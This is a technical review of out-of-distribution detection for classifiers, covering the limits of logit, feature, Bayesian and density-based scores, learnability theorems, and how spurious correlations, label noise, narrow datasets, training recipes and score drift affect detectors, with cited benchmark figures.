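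Li and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They used BART, a language model that others had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. At the 95% threshold, detectors using four logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of the sentence pairs from a set based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of the pairs from a set based on questions about Wikipedia articles. The caption result is weaker evidence because those pairs use the same three labels as the training data. They are a covariate shift, so the model's answers may well be correct.

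Combining features and logits might help if the two failed on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score. The sum did better than either score on textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Where the ID and OOD features coincide, both scores miss the same input.

### Why Bayesian uncertainty fades

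A more careful measure of uncertainty would separate two reasons for doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a blurred animal could be either a cat or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which of several plausible models is right. Bayesian methods keep a whole distribution over models and split the uncertainty accordingly:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + mutual information between label and model

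On the right-hand side, the average entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part. If two equally plausible models both give a picture a 50% chance of being a dog, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, so the total is still 1 bit, but 0.08 bits are aleatoric and 0.92 are epistemic. Many researchers have proposed the epistemic part as an OOD score because they expect models that agree on the training data to disagree far from it. Ensembles are a popular way to approximate this score.

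Li and colleagues object that the disagreement is about which known label is right, and that it shrinks as ID data accumulate. In the toy example, a few dozen pictures are consistent with both a model that gives metal a slight positive weight and one that gives it a slight negative weight. A metal reading of 10 magnifies this difference, so the models may disagree about the airplane. With a million pictures of cats and dogs, every plausible model has a metal weight close to zero, and they all label the airplane a dog, even though it is as unfamiliar as before.

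In a test of this, a Bayesian last layer on ResNet-18 features classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the range of plausible models narrowed, and OOD detection worsened toward the level of a single ordinary model.

This argument requires the training data to determine every weight that matters. If every pet had measured exactly zero for metal, the data would never constrain the metal weight, and the models could keep disagreeing about airplanes however large the training set grew. So Bayesian uncertainty fades in directions where the training data vary without affecting the label, but it can persist in directions where they don't vary at all.

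### Do density models escape?

A density model fitted to the raw inputs doesn't depend on the classifier's features, so it avoids the shared-feature problem. In the toy example, a correct model of both measurements would give the airplane about 10⁻²² times the density of an ordinary dog. But an input's density isn't quite what the operator wants to know.

Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs, q(x) the density of OOD inputs, and π the share of inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD is

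p(OOD | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

A density model estimates only p(x), the density of the training data, and not q(x), the density of OOD inputs. A rare breed of dog and a corrupted camera frame could both have p(x) = 0.001. If one input in ten is OOD, and q(x) is 0.00001 for the dog and 0.1 for the frame, the dog has a 0.1% chance of being OOD and the frame a 92% chance. No threshold on p(x) can separate them, because p(x) is the same for both.

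In a similar example from Li and colleagues, a training set contains 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that accurately learns the breeds assigns a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat's, although neither is OOD. Density also depends on the input encoding. An encoding that stretches one region tenfold divides p(x) by ten there, but the ratio q(x)/p(x) stays the same because q(x) is also divided by ten.

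Better density modelling can even make detection worse. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 matches the ID data exactly, and its density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred on −5 fits the ID data badly but gives 0.92, the best any detector can do here, because it assigns higher density to lower numbers. This helps only because the OOD data happens to lie above the ID data. If the OOD data were centred on −2 instead, the badly fitting model would drop to 0.08, while the exact model would still score 0.86.

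The team found the same tension in real data. They modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 as one Gaussian cloud per class, the model that underlies Mahalanobis distance. As they replaced the measured covariance step by step with that of a round cloud, the model fit the ID data less well, but its AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. They also trained RealNVP models, which compute exact densities, on celebrity faces. The models with the worst fit were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond a certain point, improving the fit lowered the AUROC.

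The last test used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and took its error as the OOD score. The model was trained only on ImageNet. It did reasonably well on wildlife photographs but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them.

### Wrong question or wrong estimate?

Researchers had found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 give house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images, and that models trained on pictures of clothing do the same for handwritten digits. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) offers a rival explanation for these failures, which is that the models estimate the density incorrectly. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, even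 with unlimited samples. If that expectation is right, the true density of a house number is zero, and a model that estimated the density perfectly would detect every one.

The disagreement depends on whether the ID and OOD supports overlap. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. If the supports don't overlap, exact knowledge of p(x) is enough to separate ID from OOD inputs, because p(x) is zero for every OOD input and positive for every ID input. This holds under any change of encoding. If the supports do overlap, as with the two bell curves above, no detector can be perfect, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that a wrong model can outperform the true one. Nobody can test whether natural image sets overlap, as the 2021 paper acknowledges, but it seems safe to assume that house numbers and animals don't.

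A small estimation error can make a detector fail completely. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider a million possible ID images, all equally probable, and a separate set of 10,000 OOD images. Suppose a model moves 1% of its probability to the OOD set. Each OOD image then has a probability of 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ and each ID image 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every OOD image outranks every ID image and the AUROC is 0. Yet 99% of the images the model generates are still ID, and its average log-likelihood on ID images falls by only 0.01, so the usual tests of a generative model would hardly detect the error. Something similar may happen with images of house numbers, because smooth images occupy a much smaller part of the space of possible images than textured ones do.

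They also constructed a case where the supports overlap. Using a fully trained generative model as the "true" distribution of images, they briefly trained a second model on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fit worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the true distribution.

As a remedy, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs that fall outside a model's typical set. To see what this set is, imagine 100 biased coins that each land heads 75% of the time. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are so many mixed sequences that nearly every result has around 75 heads, and these results make up the typical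 set. The typicality test succeeded on many of the known hard cases, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one generative model to another.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that the choice of set is arbitrary. Swapping one 75-head sequence for the all-heads sequence gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, but an unremarkable mixed sequence then counts as OOD. They suspect that typicality tests work by compensating for models that put too much density in the wrong places. Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on which property one checks. In many dimensions, points from a standard normal distribution lie far from the centre, so a point at the centre has an atypical length, but the average of its coordinates is zero, which is typical.

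Another remedy is to estimate the ratio of the two densities. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, defend likelihood ratios as a principled method rather than a patch for a broken one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports them when p and q are known, because it guarantees that ranking inputs by p(x)/q(x) catches the most OOD inputs at any given false-alarm rate. The model centred on −5 did so well because it ranks inputs in nearly the same order as this ratio. But someone has to supply q, and as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out, a ratio built for one kind of OOD data loses power against other kinds.

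### What the theorems establish

The same paper proves that no score works against every kind of OOD data, even with perfect knowledge of the ID distribution. The proof assumes that the score doesn't determine the input over some range of scores that ID inputs reach with positive probability. A different distribution of inputs can then produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so the detector flags ID inputs and these OOD inputs at equal rates, whatever the threshold.

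For example, suppose the ID data are points from a round two-dimensional bell curve, and the score is the density, which depends only on the distance from the centre. If we move each point around the centre, keeping its distance fixed, until it lands on the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, all the points end up on one line but their scores don't change. These points are still detectable under the theorem, since a detector that checks whether x₁ equals x₂ would catch them all, but that detector would miss other outliers.

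Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether training examples can reveal which score to use. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, treats this as a learning problem. They specify a family of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, and an algorithm uses n ID examples to pick a rule from a family of detection rules. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, the chosen rule's expected error approaches that of the best rule in that family, at a single rate that holds for every pair of distributions.

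If the family includes every possible pair, detection is not learnable as long as the algorithm has at least two rules that flag different inputs. Ruling out overlap between the supports isn't enough to rescue it. Fang and colleagues prove that detection over all non-overlapping pairs remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- For every input, at least one rule flags it as OOD.
- The family of rules has a finite VC dimension, meaning a limit on how many points the rules can label in every possible combination.
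- There is no finite limit on how many distinct inputs a rule can accept as ID.

In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible. It isn't enough for out-of-distribution detection, because the training examples are all in-distribution and don't determine whether the points between them are too.

They also give an exact condition for fully connected networks, and for softmax or energy scores computed from them. If the loss penalizes calling a familiar input OOD at least as heavily as giving it the wrong known label, then some architecture makes detection learnable over all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in theory, since there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures of CIFAR-10's size. This doesn't help in practice, because if any unseen image might be OOD, a learner can safely accept only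 the images already in the training set.

In 2022, Fang's group conjectured that a finite VC dimension is enough for OOD detection to be learnable whenever some rule in the family makes no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disprove this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, using a family with a VC dimension of 1 in which each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. They also show that if half the inputs are OOD, every learning algorithm has an expected error of at least 25% on some pair of non-overlapping in-distribution and OOD distributions.

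The more encouraging results come from a looser definition of learning. Uniform learning requires one sample size, fixed in advance, that is enough for every pair in the family. Non-uniform learning lets the algorithm keep drawing examples until it has enough, with no limit set in advance.

| Assumption about the ID and OOD data | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Supports don't overlap | Not possible in general | Not possible in general |
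| Supports lie more than a known distance τ apart | Possible | Possible if the ID support also has a known maximum width |
| Supports don't overlap, and the ID or the OOD density changes gradually, within known limits | Possible | Possible if the ID support also has a known maximum width |
| Supports don't overlap, and the ID support is convex (no holes or dents), in two or more dimensions | Not possible in general | Not possible in general |
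| The same, and the ID data have a density | Possible | Not possible in general, even with a known maximum width |

The learner for a known gap is close to a nearest-neighbour detector. It accepts every input within distance τ of a training example and rejects the rest. No OOD input can lie that close to a training example, and as examples accumulate, the accepted region covers more and more of the ID data. Fang and colleagues likewise show that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in the long run when such a gap exists, provided the input space is closed and bounded and the known classes are learnable.

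The gap must exist in the space where the detector measures distance. The toy airplane is ten units from the nearest ordinary dog when the detector uses both measurements, but zero units away when it uses only the feature the network kept. Learnability also compares an algorithm only with the best rule in its family. If every rule in the family depends on the snout alone, an algorithm that accepts the airplane can still count as a complete success, because no rule in the family does better.

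Fang and colleagues leave the question open for near-OOD inputs, noting that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlapping supports. Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer it with their results on gradually changing densities, which require no gap between supports, but an engineer seldom knows how fast the density of natural images can change.

A detector can still work well on a particular kind of OOD data under these theorems, which concern guarantees across a whole family of possibilities, including the hardest, and assume that the learner has no OOD examples. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed because real datasets and benchmarks have convenient properties and present average cases rather than worst cases. They leave identifying those properties to later work.

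## Which faults of the training set and training recipe reach the detector?

A fault in the training data can reach a detector by changing the features the network learns, or by distorting the averages, ranges and stored examples that an engineer later computes from those features. To test whether a particular fault reaches the detector, researchers change one thing about the training, keep the rest fixed and measure the detector again. If they freeze a network that was never trained on the faulty data, the fault can reach the detector only through what they fit on top of that network.

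### Backgrounds that stand in for the object

Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The background is spuriously correlated with the label, because it usually matches the label without defining it, and a classifier can do well by using little else. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first released in 2021, Ming, Yin and Li studied how such correlations affect detectors. They separate an image's core features, such as the bird's body, from its spurious features, such as the water. An image with a familiar background but no bird, such as a photograph of an empty lake, is "spurious OOD".

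Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) summarize that work in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They report that detection got worse as the correlation strengthened and that spurious OOD images were especially hard to catch. Detectors that used the features, such as Mahalanobis distance, did better than the others, mostly on OOD images whose backgrounds were also unfamiliar.

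A small example shows why a detector accepts the lake. Suppose a network has one feature for the bird's body (+2 for a waterbird, −2 for a landbird) and one for the background (+4 for water, −4 for land). If 90% of waterbirds appear on water and 90% of landbirds on land, the average waterbird lies at (2, 3.2) and the average landbird at (−2, −3.2). The table gives each image's distance to the nearer average and the softmax confidence computed from the two distances.

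| Image | Features | Distance to nearer class mean | Softmax confidence | Distance after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (2, 4) | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | (2, −4) | 4.08 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Empty lake | (0, 4) | 2.15 | 0.995 | 2 |

The lake photograph lies closer to a class mean than a photograph of a real waterbird on land does, so any threshold that rejects the lake also rejects the bird. Softmax fails in the same way, because the bird's body suggests one class and its background the other, while nothing in the lake photograph counts against "waterbird".

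The last column comes from a simplified version of SPROD, the detector that Zohrabi and colleagues propose. The simplified version leaves out SPROD's initial scaling of every feature vector to length 1. SPROD computes one average per class and classifies the training images with these averages. It then splits each class by the result, so that the waterbirds it mistook for landbirds get their own average. Finally, it reassigns each training image to the nearest average within its class and recomputes the averages. A new image's score is its distance to the nearest average. In the example, the four averages end up at (2, 4), (2, −4), (−2, −4) and (−2, 4). Every bird lies on one of them, and the lake is two units from the nearest.

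This repair doesn't need anyone to label the backgrounds, but it does need a network that kept the body feature.

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other post-hoc detectors on five datasets, mainly using ResNet-50 features. These are the AUROCs for four of the detectors:

| ID classes | OOD images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
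| Waterbirds (2) | Backgrounds with no bird | 0.623 | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| CelebA, faces sorted by hair colour (2) | Bald men | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.616 |
| UrbanCars, city and country cars (2) | Backgrounds with no car | 0.385 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.974 |
| Animals MetaCoCo (24) | Two held-out animals | 0.797 | 0.629 | 0.797 | 0.821 |
| ImageNet classes with known shortcuts (100) | The shortcut alone, such as a bird feeder | 0.831 | 0.584 | 0.774 | 0.853 |

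An AUROC of 0.385 is worse than guessing, because it means the softmax detector scored a scene without a car as more familiar than an image of a car in more than 60% of pairs. The same reversal occurs in the toy example, where the empty lake scores as more familiar than the waterbird on land.

The nearest-neighbour detector almost matches SPROD on Waterbirds, probably because it stores individual examples, including the few waterbirds on land, instead of averaging them. Mahalanobis distance does well on UrbanCars and badly on the two datasets with many classes. A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, does the opposite, scoring 0.474 on UrbanCars and 0.819 on the animal dataset. No detector does well on CelebA. Other researchers have noted that CelebA contains many wrong labels, so the spurious correlation may not be the only cause.

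Because these five datasets differ in many ways besides their correlations, the team also varied the correlation within Waterbirds, from 50%, where the background doesn't predict the label, to 90%. Detection generally declined as the correlation rose, most of all for scores computed from the network's outputs. The team also found that fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds usually made detection worse, especially for detectors that use the features. A frozen network pretrained on other data hasn't learned the Waterbirds correlation, so the correlation can harm detection only through the class averages, the stored examples or the new output layer. When the network is fine-tuned, its features can learn the correlation too.

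The choice of score affects detection even when the features and averages stay the same. Replacing SPROD's nearest distance with a softmax over the distances made detection much worse on the two-class datasets and somewhat worse on the others.

### Rare groups, rare classes and stray images

The waterbirds on land are an imbalance inside a class, and the Mahalanobis formula shows how rare a group can be before it looks out-of-distribution. Suppose a feature takes one value for a share p of the class and another value for the rest. The class variance on that feature grows with p, and the squared distance from the rare group to the class mean works out as

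M² = (1 − p) / p

So however far apart the two values are, a group that makes up 10% of its class has a squared distance of 9, and one that makes up 1% has a squared distance of 99.

In the bird example, if the body feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, the empty lake, which is two units from either class on that feature, has a squared distance of about 16. At a 90% correlation, a threshold of 12 accepts the waterbirds on land and flags the lake. At a 99% correlation, the waterbirds on land have squared distances of 99 from their own class and 64 from the landbirds. Both are far above the lake's 16, so no threshold can accept these birds and still flag the lake. The data contain both kinds of waterbird in each case, and only the proportions differ.

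Whole classes can also be too rare in the training data. For example, a classifier that distinguishes a common animal from a rare one might receive a photograph whose details are 99 times as likely for the rare animal. If both classes are equally frequent in the training data, an ideal classifier gives the rare animal a probability of 0.99. If the common animal is 99 times as frequent, the same photograph gets 0.5 for each class, the lowest possible maximum softmax probability for two classes. These probabilities are correct for the training data, but a detector that treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input will flag the photograph even though it shows a known class.

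Distance-based detectors have a different problem with rare classes because they estimate the class mean from too few images. If the features follow a bell curve in d independent directions and the mean comes from n images, the squared distance of a new image from that mean averages d(1 + 1/n) instead of d. For 2,048 features and ten images, that is 2,253 instead of 2,048. A threshold that accepts 95% of images from well-sampled classes would be about 2,154, so it would flag roughly 92% of the rare class. With 1,300 images, the excess is 1.6, which hardly matters. This calculation exaggerates the harm if the features vary in only a few directions; with ten directions and ten images, the detector would flag about 8% of the rare class.

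Nearest-neighbour detectors can fail more abruptly. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested values of k from 50 to 1,000 on ImageNet, which has about 1,300 training images per class, enough to make those values reasonable. If a class had only 40 images, the 50th neighbour of each would belong to another class, so the whole class would look far from the training data.

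The usual measures may not reveal these faults. If a class makes up 1% of the held-out ID images, a detector can reject all of them and still accept 95% of ID images overall. To notice this, an operator has to check the acceptance rate for each class.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to images that don't belong in the training set. Suppose a cluster of airplanes mislabeled "dog" makes up a share p of that class. Their squared distance from the contaminated mean can't exceed (1 − p)/p, because they also inflate the variance that the detector divides by. With a single feature and the usual threshold of 3.84, the detector accepts the airplanes once they make up about 21% of the class. With 100 features, where the threshold is 124 and the 99 ordinary features contribute about 99, roughly 4% is enough.

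Other detectors differ in how much contamination they tolerate. A box monitor stretches its box to include a single stray image. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 50 ignores a lone stray but accepts images near a cluster of 50 or more. Such contamination occurs even in well-known datasets. Rozumnyi's team found 655 stray images in the ImageNet validation set, or 1.3% of the set.

Deliberate poisoning also exploits the detector's dependence on training data. Someone who can add examples to the training set can influence the network, and if the engineer fits the detector to the same set, the planted examples also help define what the detector treats as normal. Fitting the detector to a separate, trusted set avoids the distorted statistics, but the detector still uses the features that the poisoned network learned.

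### Wrong labels

*A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) studied how label noise affects OOD detection. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the study used a small-scale benchmark with several datasets and network designs, and found that detectors performed worse when built on networks that were less accurate on ID images. The suggested explanation was that detectors mainly separate correctly classified images from everything else, so misclassified ID images look much like OOD images to them, and label noise leads to more misclassified images.

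Wrong labels can also spoil a detector's fit when the network is sound. In the earlier classifier that uses snout length, the average cat is at −5, the average dog is at 5, and the variance within each class is 1. An unfamiliar animal at 0, midway between the two, has a squared distance of 25 from both classes, far above the threshold of 3.84. If 20% of the cats and 20% of the dogs have each other's labels, the class means move to −3 and 3, and the variance rises to 17 because each class now contains both cats and dogs. The unfamiliar animal's squared distance falls to 0.53. Resetting the threshold to accept 95% of correctly labelled pets doesn't help, since the new threshold is 0.78, which is still above the animal's distance.

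A nearest-neighbour detector that pools all the training images doesn't use the labels, so in this example it would still find no stored animal near 0. Label noise can affect this detector only by changing what the network learns, and it can't affect a density model of the raw inputs.

Krumpl and colleagues used 56 networks trained on ImageNet to test whether detectors confuse OOD images with ID images the network misclassifies. They measured how well each detector separated OOD images from correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, but they didn't vary the label noise. GRAM, one of the detectors in the table, compares statistics from many of the network's layers with those of the training images.

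| Detector | AUROC, correct ID against OOD | AUROC, misclassified ID against OOD | AUROC, correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The explanation fits the softmax detector well but does not fit GRAM. We estimate from these figures that if the network's error rate rose from 24% to 40% and each group of images kept its scores, the extra mistakes alone would lower the softmax AUROC from 0.852 to 0.815 and leave GRAM's at 0.897. Label noise probably changes the features too, so it could still harm GRAM. GRAM also can't identify the mistakes, because it separates correctly classified from misclassified images no better than chance.

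### Training on a narrow range of images

The faults so far involve wrong examples or unbalanced data, but a clean, balanced dataset can still be a problem if it shows only one kind of picture, such as microscope slides from a single process. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied eight such datasets, of colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and rubbish. They held out about a third of the classes in each and fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the rest. The detectors then had to flag both the held-out classes and pictures of an entirely different kind, including digits, house numbers, landscapes and chest X-rays.

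Several detectors struggled to tell tissue slides from unrelated pictures such as house numbers, which one would expect to be easy. Maximum softmax, energy, ReAct and SCALE (a method that rescales activations) each averaged an FPR@95 between 51% and 55% on the unrelated pictures. This study reverses the usual convention for FPR@95, so these detectors falsely flagged more than half of the familiar pictures when set to catch 95% of the unrelated ones. Nearest neighbours did better, at 35.0%, and Mahalanobis distance did better still, at 25.6%. On held-out classes, all eight detectors in the study had an FPR@95 of 70% or more.

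Yang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the features. All tissue slides have much the same colours and texture, so the network can drop these properties, as the cat-dog network dropped the metal measurement. Networks trained on varied photographs are more likely to keep them, because scenery and texture often differ between classes. Yang and colleagues also use a simple linear model to show that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, encourages this loss of variety, because removing any direction that carries no information about the label reduces the penalty.

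To measure the loss, they used the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the features spread their variance. If λ̂ᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i, the effective rank is

r = exp(−Σ λ̂ᵢ log λ̂ᵢ)

Features that vary in ten equally important directions have an effective rank of 10. The ResNet-50 had 2,048 features, but their effective rank was only 5.2 after training on six classes of colon tissue. On six of the eight datasets, the rank was close to the number of classes. The rocks and rubbish datasets, whose images vary widely within each class, gave ranks of 308 and 79.

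The abandoned directions don't have to be completely empty, which may be why Mahalanobis distance does better than the other scores. Suppose familiar images vary in one direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an image of a house number is shifted by 0.1 in that direction. The shift adds 0.01 to the squared distance that a nearest-neighbour detector uses, but 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The team found such traces in 38 of 40 train-and-test splits, where OOD images had more energy outside the main class directions than ID images did. The advantage is fragile, because adding 0.01 to each variance to make the covariance matrix easier to invert reduces the contribution from 100 to about 1.

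A low effective rank doesn't reliably predict failure on individual datasets. The colon and clothing networks had both lost nearly all their variety, but energy's FPR@95 on unrelated pictures was 70.7% for colon and only 15.8% for clothing. Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of only 12.7% for colon, much better than its average. It did far worse on food, at 52.2%, but the food classifier was only 53% accurate, so some of the poor averages may come from networks that hadn't learned their classes well.

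Comparing datasets can't isolate narrowness as the cause, because datasets also differ in size, resolution and difficulty. A better test is to take a network with varied features and train it further on narrow data. Yang and colleagues did this with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a large, varied image collection. When they left the network frozen and fitted Mahalanobis distance to its features, the average FPR@95 on unrelated pictures was 1.1%. After they fine-tuned it on the narrow datasets, the average rose to 22.3%. The change in the network caused this increase, since the detector's formula and the images used to fit it were the same both times.

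### One dataset, many networks

Fine-tuning also had a benefit, lowering the FPR@95 on held-out classes from 81.2% to 68.3%. The frozen network easily separated house numbers from tissue slides, but its training hadn't specifically required it to distinguish one type of tissue from another. On colon tissue, its FPR@95 for held-out classes was 100%.

Yang and colleagues also trained the ResNet-50 in two other ways. Supervised contrastive learning pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. Teacher-guided training, which they propose, takes the features of a frozen DINOv2, removes the part that separates the classes, and trains the ResNet-50 to predict the remainder while it learns to classify. DINOv2 is not needed after training. The table gives the average FPR@95 of Mahalanobis distance over the eight datasets.

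| Network | Unrelated pictures | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 32.0% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1% | 81.2% |

With the same labelled images and scoring formula, results on unrelated pictures ranged from 1.1% to 32.0%. The network that did best on those pictures did worst on held-out classes. Part of the variation comes from outside data, because DINOv2, used directly or as a teacher, brings in what it learned from other images. But standard and contrastive training both use only the narrow dataset after initialization, and their results still differ by 6.4 percentage points on unrelated pictures and 10.7 on held-out classes.

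Krumpl and colleagues used almost no outside data. Their 56 networks were all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and none had been optimised for OOD detection. The networks differed in their training recipes, including the loss, the length of training and the ways of altering images during training. They tested 21 detectors on eight OOD sets, which ranged from lookalikes of the ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

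Among networks up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, 76.2%, more accurate classifiers tended to support better OOD detection, as many researchers had assumed. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for these networks, but slightly negative, at −0.08, for more accurate ones. Over all the networks it was 0.04, which hides both trends.

The upward trend may not show a general benefit of accuracy, because most of the low-accuracy networks came from adversarial training recipes, which teach a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. These recipes lower accuracy and also narrow the gaps between the logits, so the trend could reflect something particular to adversarial training.

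Some training recipes that raise accuracy make the features less useful to a detector. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits, so the scores of ID and OOD images overlapped more. Training on blended images also teaches the network to divide its prediction between classes, which makes low confidence a poorer sign that an image is unfamiliar.

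The detectors responded very differently to these changes. ReAct and SCALE worked best, or nearly so, on the original ResNet-50 recipe and did much worse on some newer ones. Both methods alter activations in ways that suit the patterns that recipe produces, and their developers probably designed and tested them on networks trained with it. GRAM lost only 1.7 percentage points of AUROC on average from the baseline to the other networks. SCALE still had the best average rank among the 21 detectors, 5.15 against GRAM's 6.54, so an engineer who knows that SCALE suits her network has good reason to choose it.

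The team used a statistical analysis to divide the variation in AUROC among its causes. The kind of OOD image accounted for 34%, and the pairing of training recipe and detector for 21%, far more than either the recipe or the detector alone. This means that a recipe that helps one detector often hurts another. When the team left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

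All 56 networks were trained on ImageNet, with the same mislabelled images, shortcuts and missing classes, so these faults can't explain why a detector succeeded on one network and failed on another. The Waterbirds experiments and the fine-tuned DINOv2 show that faults in the data do reach detectors, but the training recipe influences how much of a fault ends up in the features, and the detector's score determines how much of that affects the result. Knowing the training set is therefore not enough to predict how well a detector will work.

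The detectors that take the most from the training data were not the most fragile. For networks with unusual or heavily regularised training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend nearest neighbours, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis distance, all of which use statistics or examples from the training set. ReAct takes only one percentile from the training set and SCALE takes none, yet both were less stable. One likely reason is that engineers recompute reference statistics for each network, so the statistics change with its features, while a fixed rule about activations does not. The instability remained even though the team retuned ReAct and SCALE for each network on a validation set that included OOD images, which is more help than most engineers would have. These results come from a single architecture, though a preliminary check on vision transformers agreed with the main findings.

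## What happens when familiar inputs are degraded or deliberately altered?

Engineers usually set a detector's threshold using clean images. If fog or a dirty lens later changes how familiar inputs look, their scores change but the threshold stays the same. The detector may then reject images that the network still classifies correctly.

### How a threshold drifts

Suppose a detector flags images with high scores as unfamiliar, and the scores of clean familiar images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If fog raises the mean to 1, the threshold is 0.645 standard deviations above it, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 26%.

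The effect on detection depends on whether the new conditions also shift the scores of OOD inputs. In the table, OOD scores are assumed to start with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Change | False alarms | OOD inputs caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% | 0.98 |
| Familiar scores rise by 1 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 26% | 99% | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.4% | 64% | 0.98 |

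When all scores move together, the AUROC stays the same, so a benchmark that reports only AUROC can't reveal this drift. A fall in the scores is more dangerous than a rise because the detector misses 36% of OOD inputs instead of 9%, while the operator sees fewer false alarms, which looks like an improvement.

If fog raises all scores by 1, the engineer can move the threshold to 2.645, and the detector will again flag 5% of familiar inputs and 91% of OOD inputs. If fog raises only the familiar scores, the new threshold still flags 5% of familiar inputs but only 64% of OOD inputs. In both cases she needs familiar images taken in fog to find the new threshold. She can't tell from the overall alarm rate that the scores have drifted, because the detector would also flag 26% of inputs on a clear day if 24% of them were OOD.

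Small shifts in many features can together cause a large change in a detector's score. Suppose haze shifts every feature by 0.3 standard deviations, the features are independent, and a Mahalanobis detector has a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images. With one feature, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%. With 100 features it rises to 16%, and with 2,048 it rises to 87%, because the detector adds up the deviations across features. Real features aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how the effect grows with the number of features.

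### Blur or a new class?

Ideally a detector would react strongly to a new class and weakly to a change in appearance. Most OOD sets can't be used to test this, because their images differ from the training images in both source and class.

In *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mariani, Klomp and colleagues showed that the way test images are resized can change a detector's measured performance. They used several standard methods to shrink Tiny ImageNet pictures from 64×64 to 32×32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images. Although the pictures' content stayed the same, the choice of method changed the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance considerably and that of the maximum softmax probability much less. One of the methods leaves visible noise in the pictures, and a ready-made set of shrunken images that many researchers had used for testing also contains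 visible noise.

Mariani and colleagues also found that detectors better at flagging new classes were better at flagging images of CIFAR-10 classes from the same OOD datasets. They concluded that detectors rely mostly on covariate shift and largely ignore semantic shift. The correlation suggests that detectors use differences between sources, but they could also use differences between classes, so it is weaker evidence that they ignore semantic shift.

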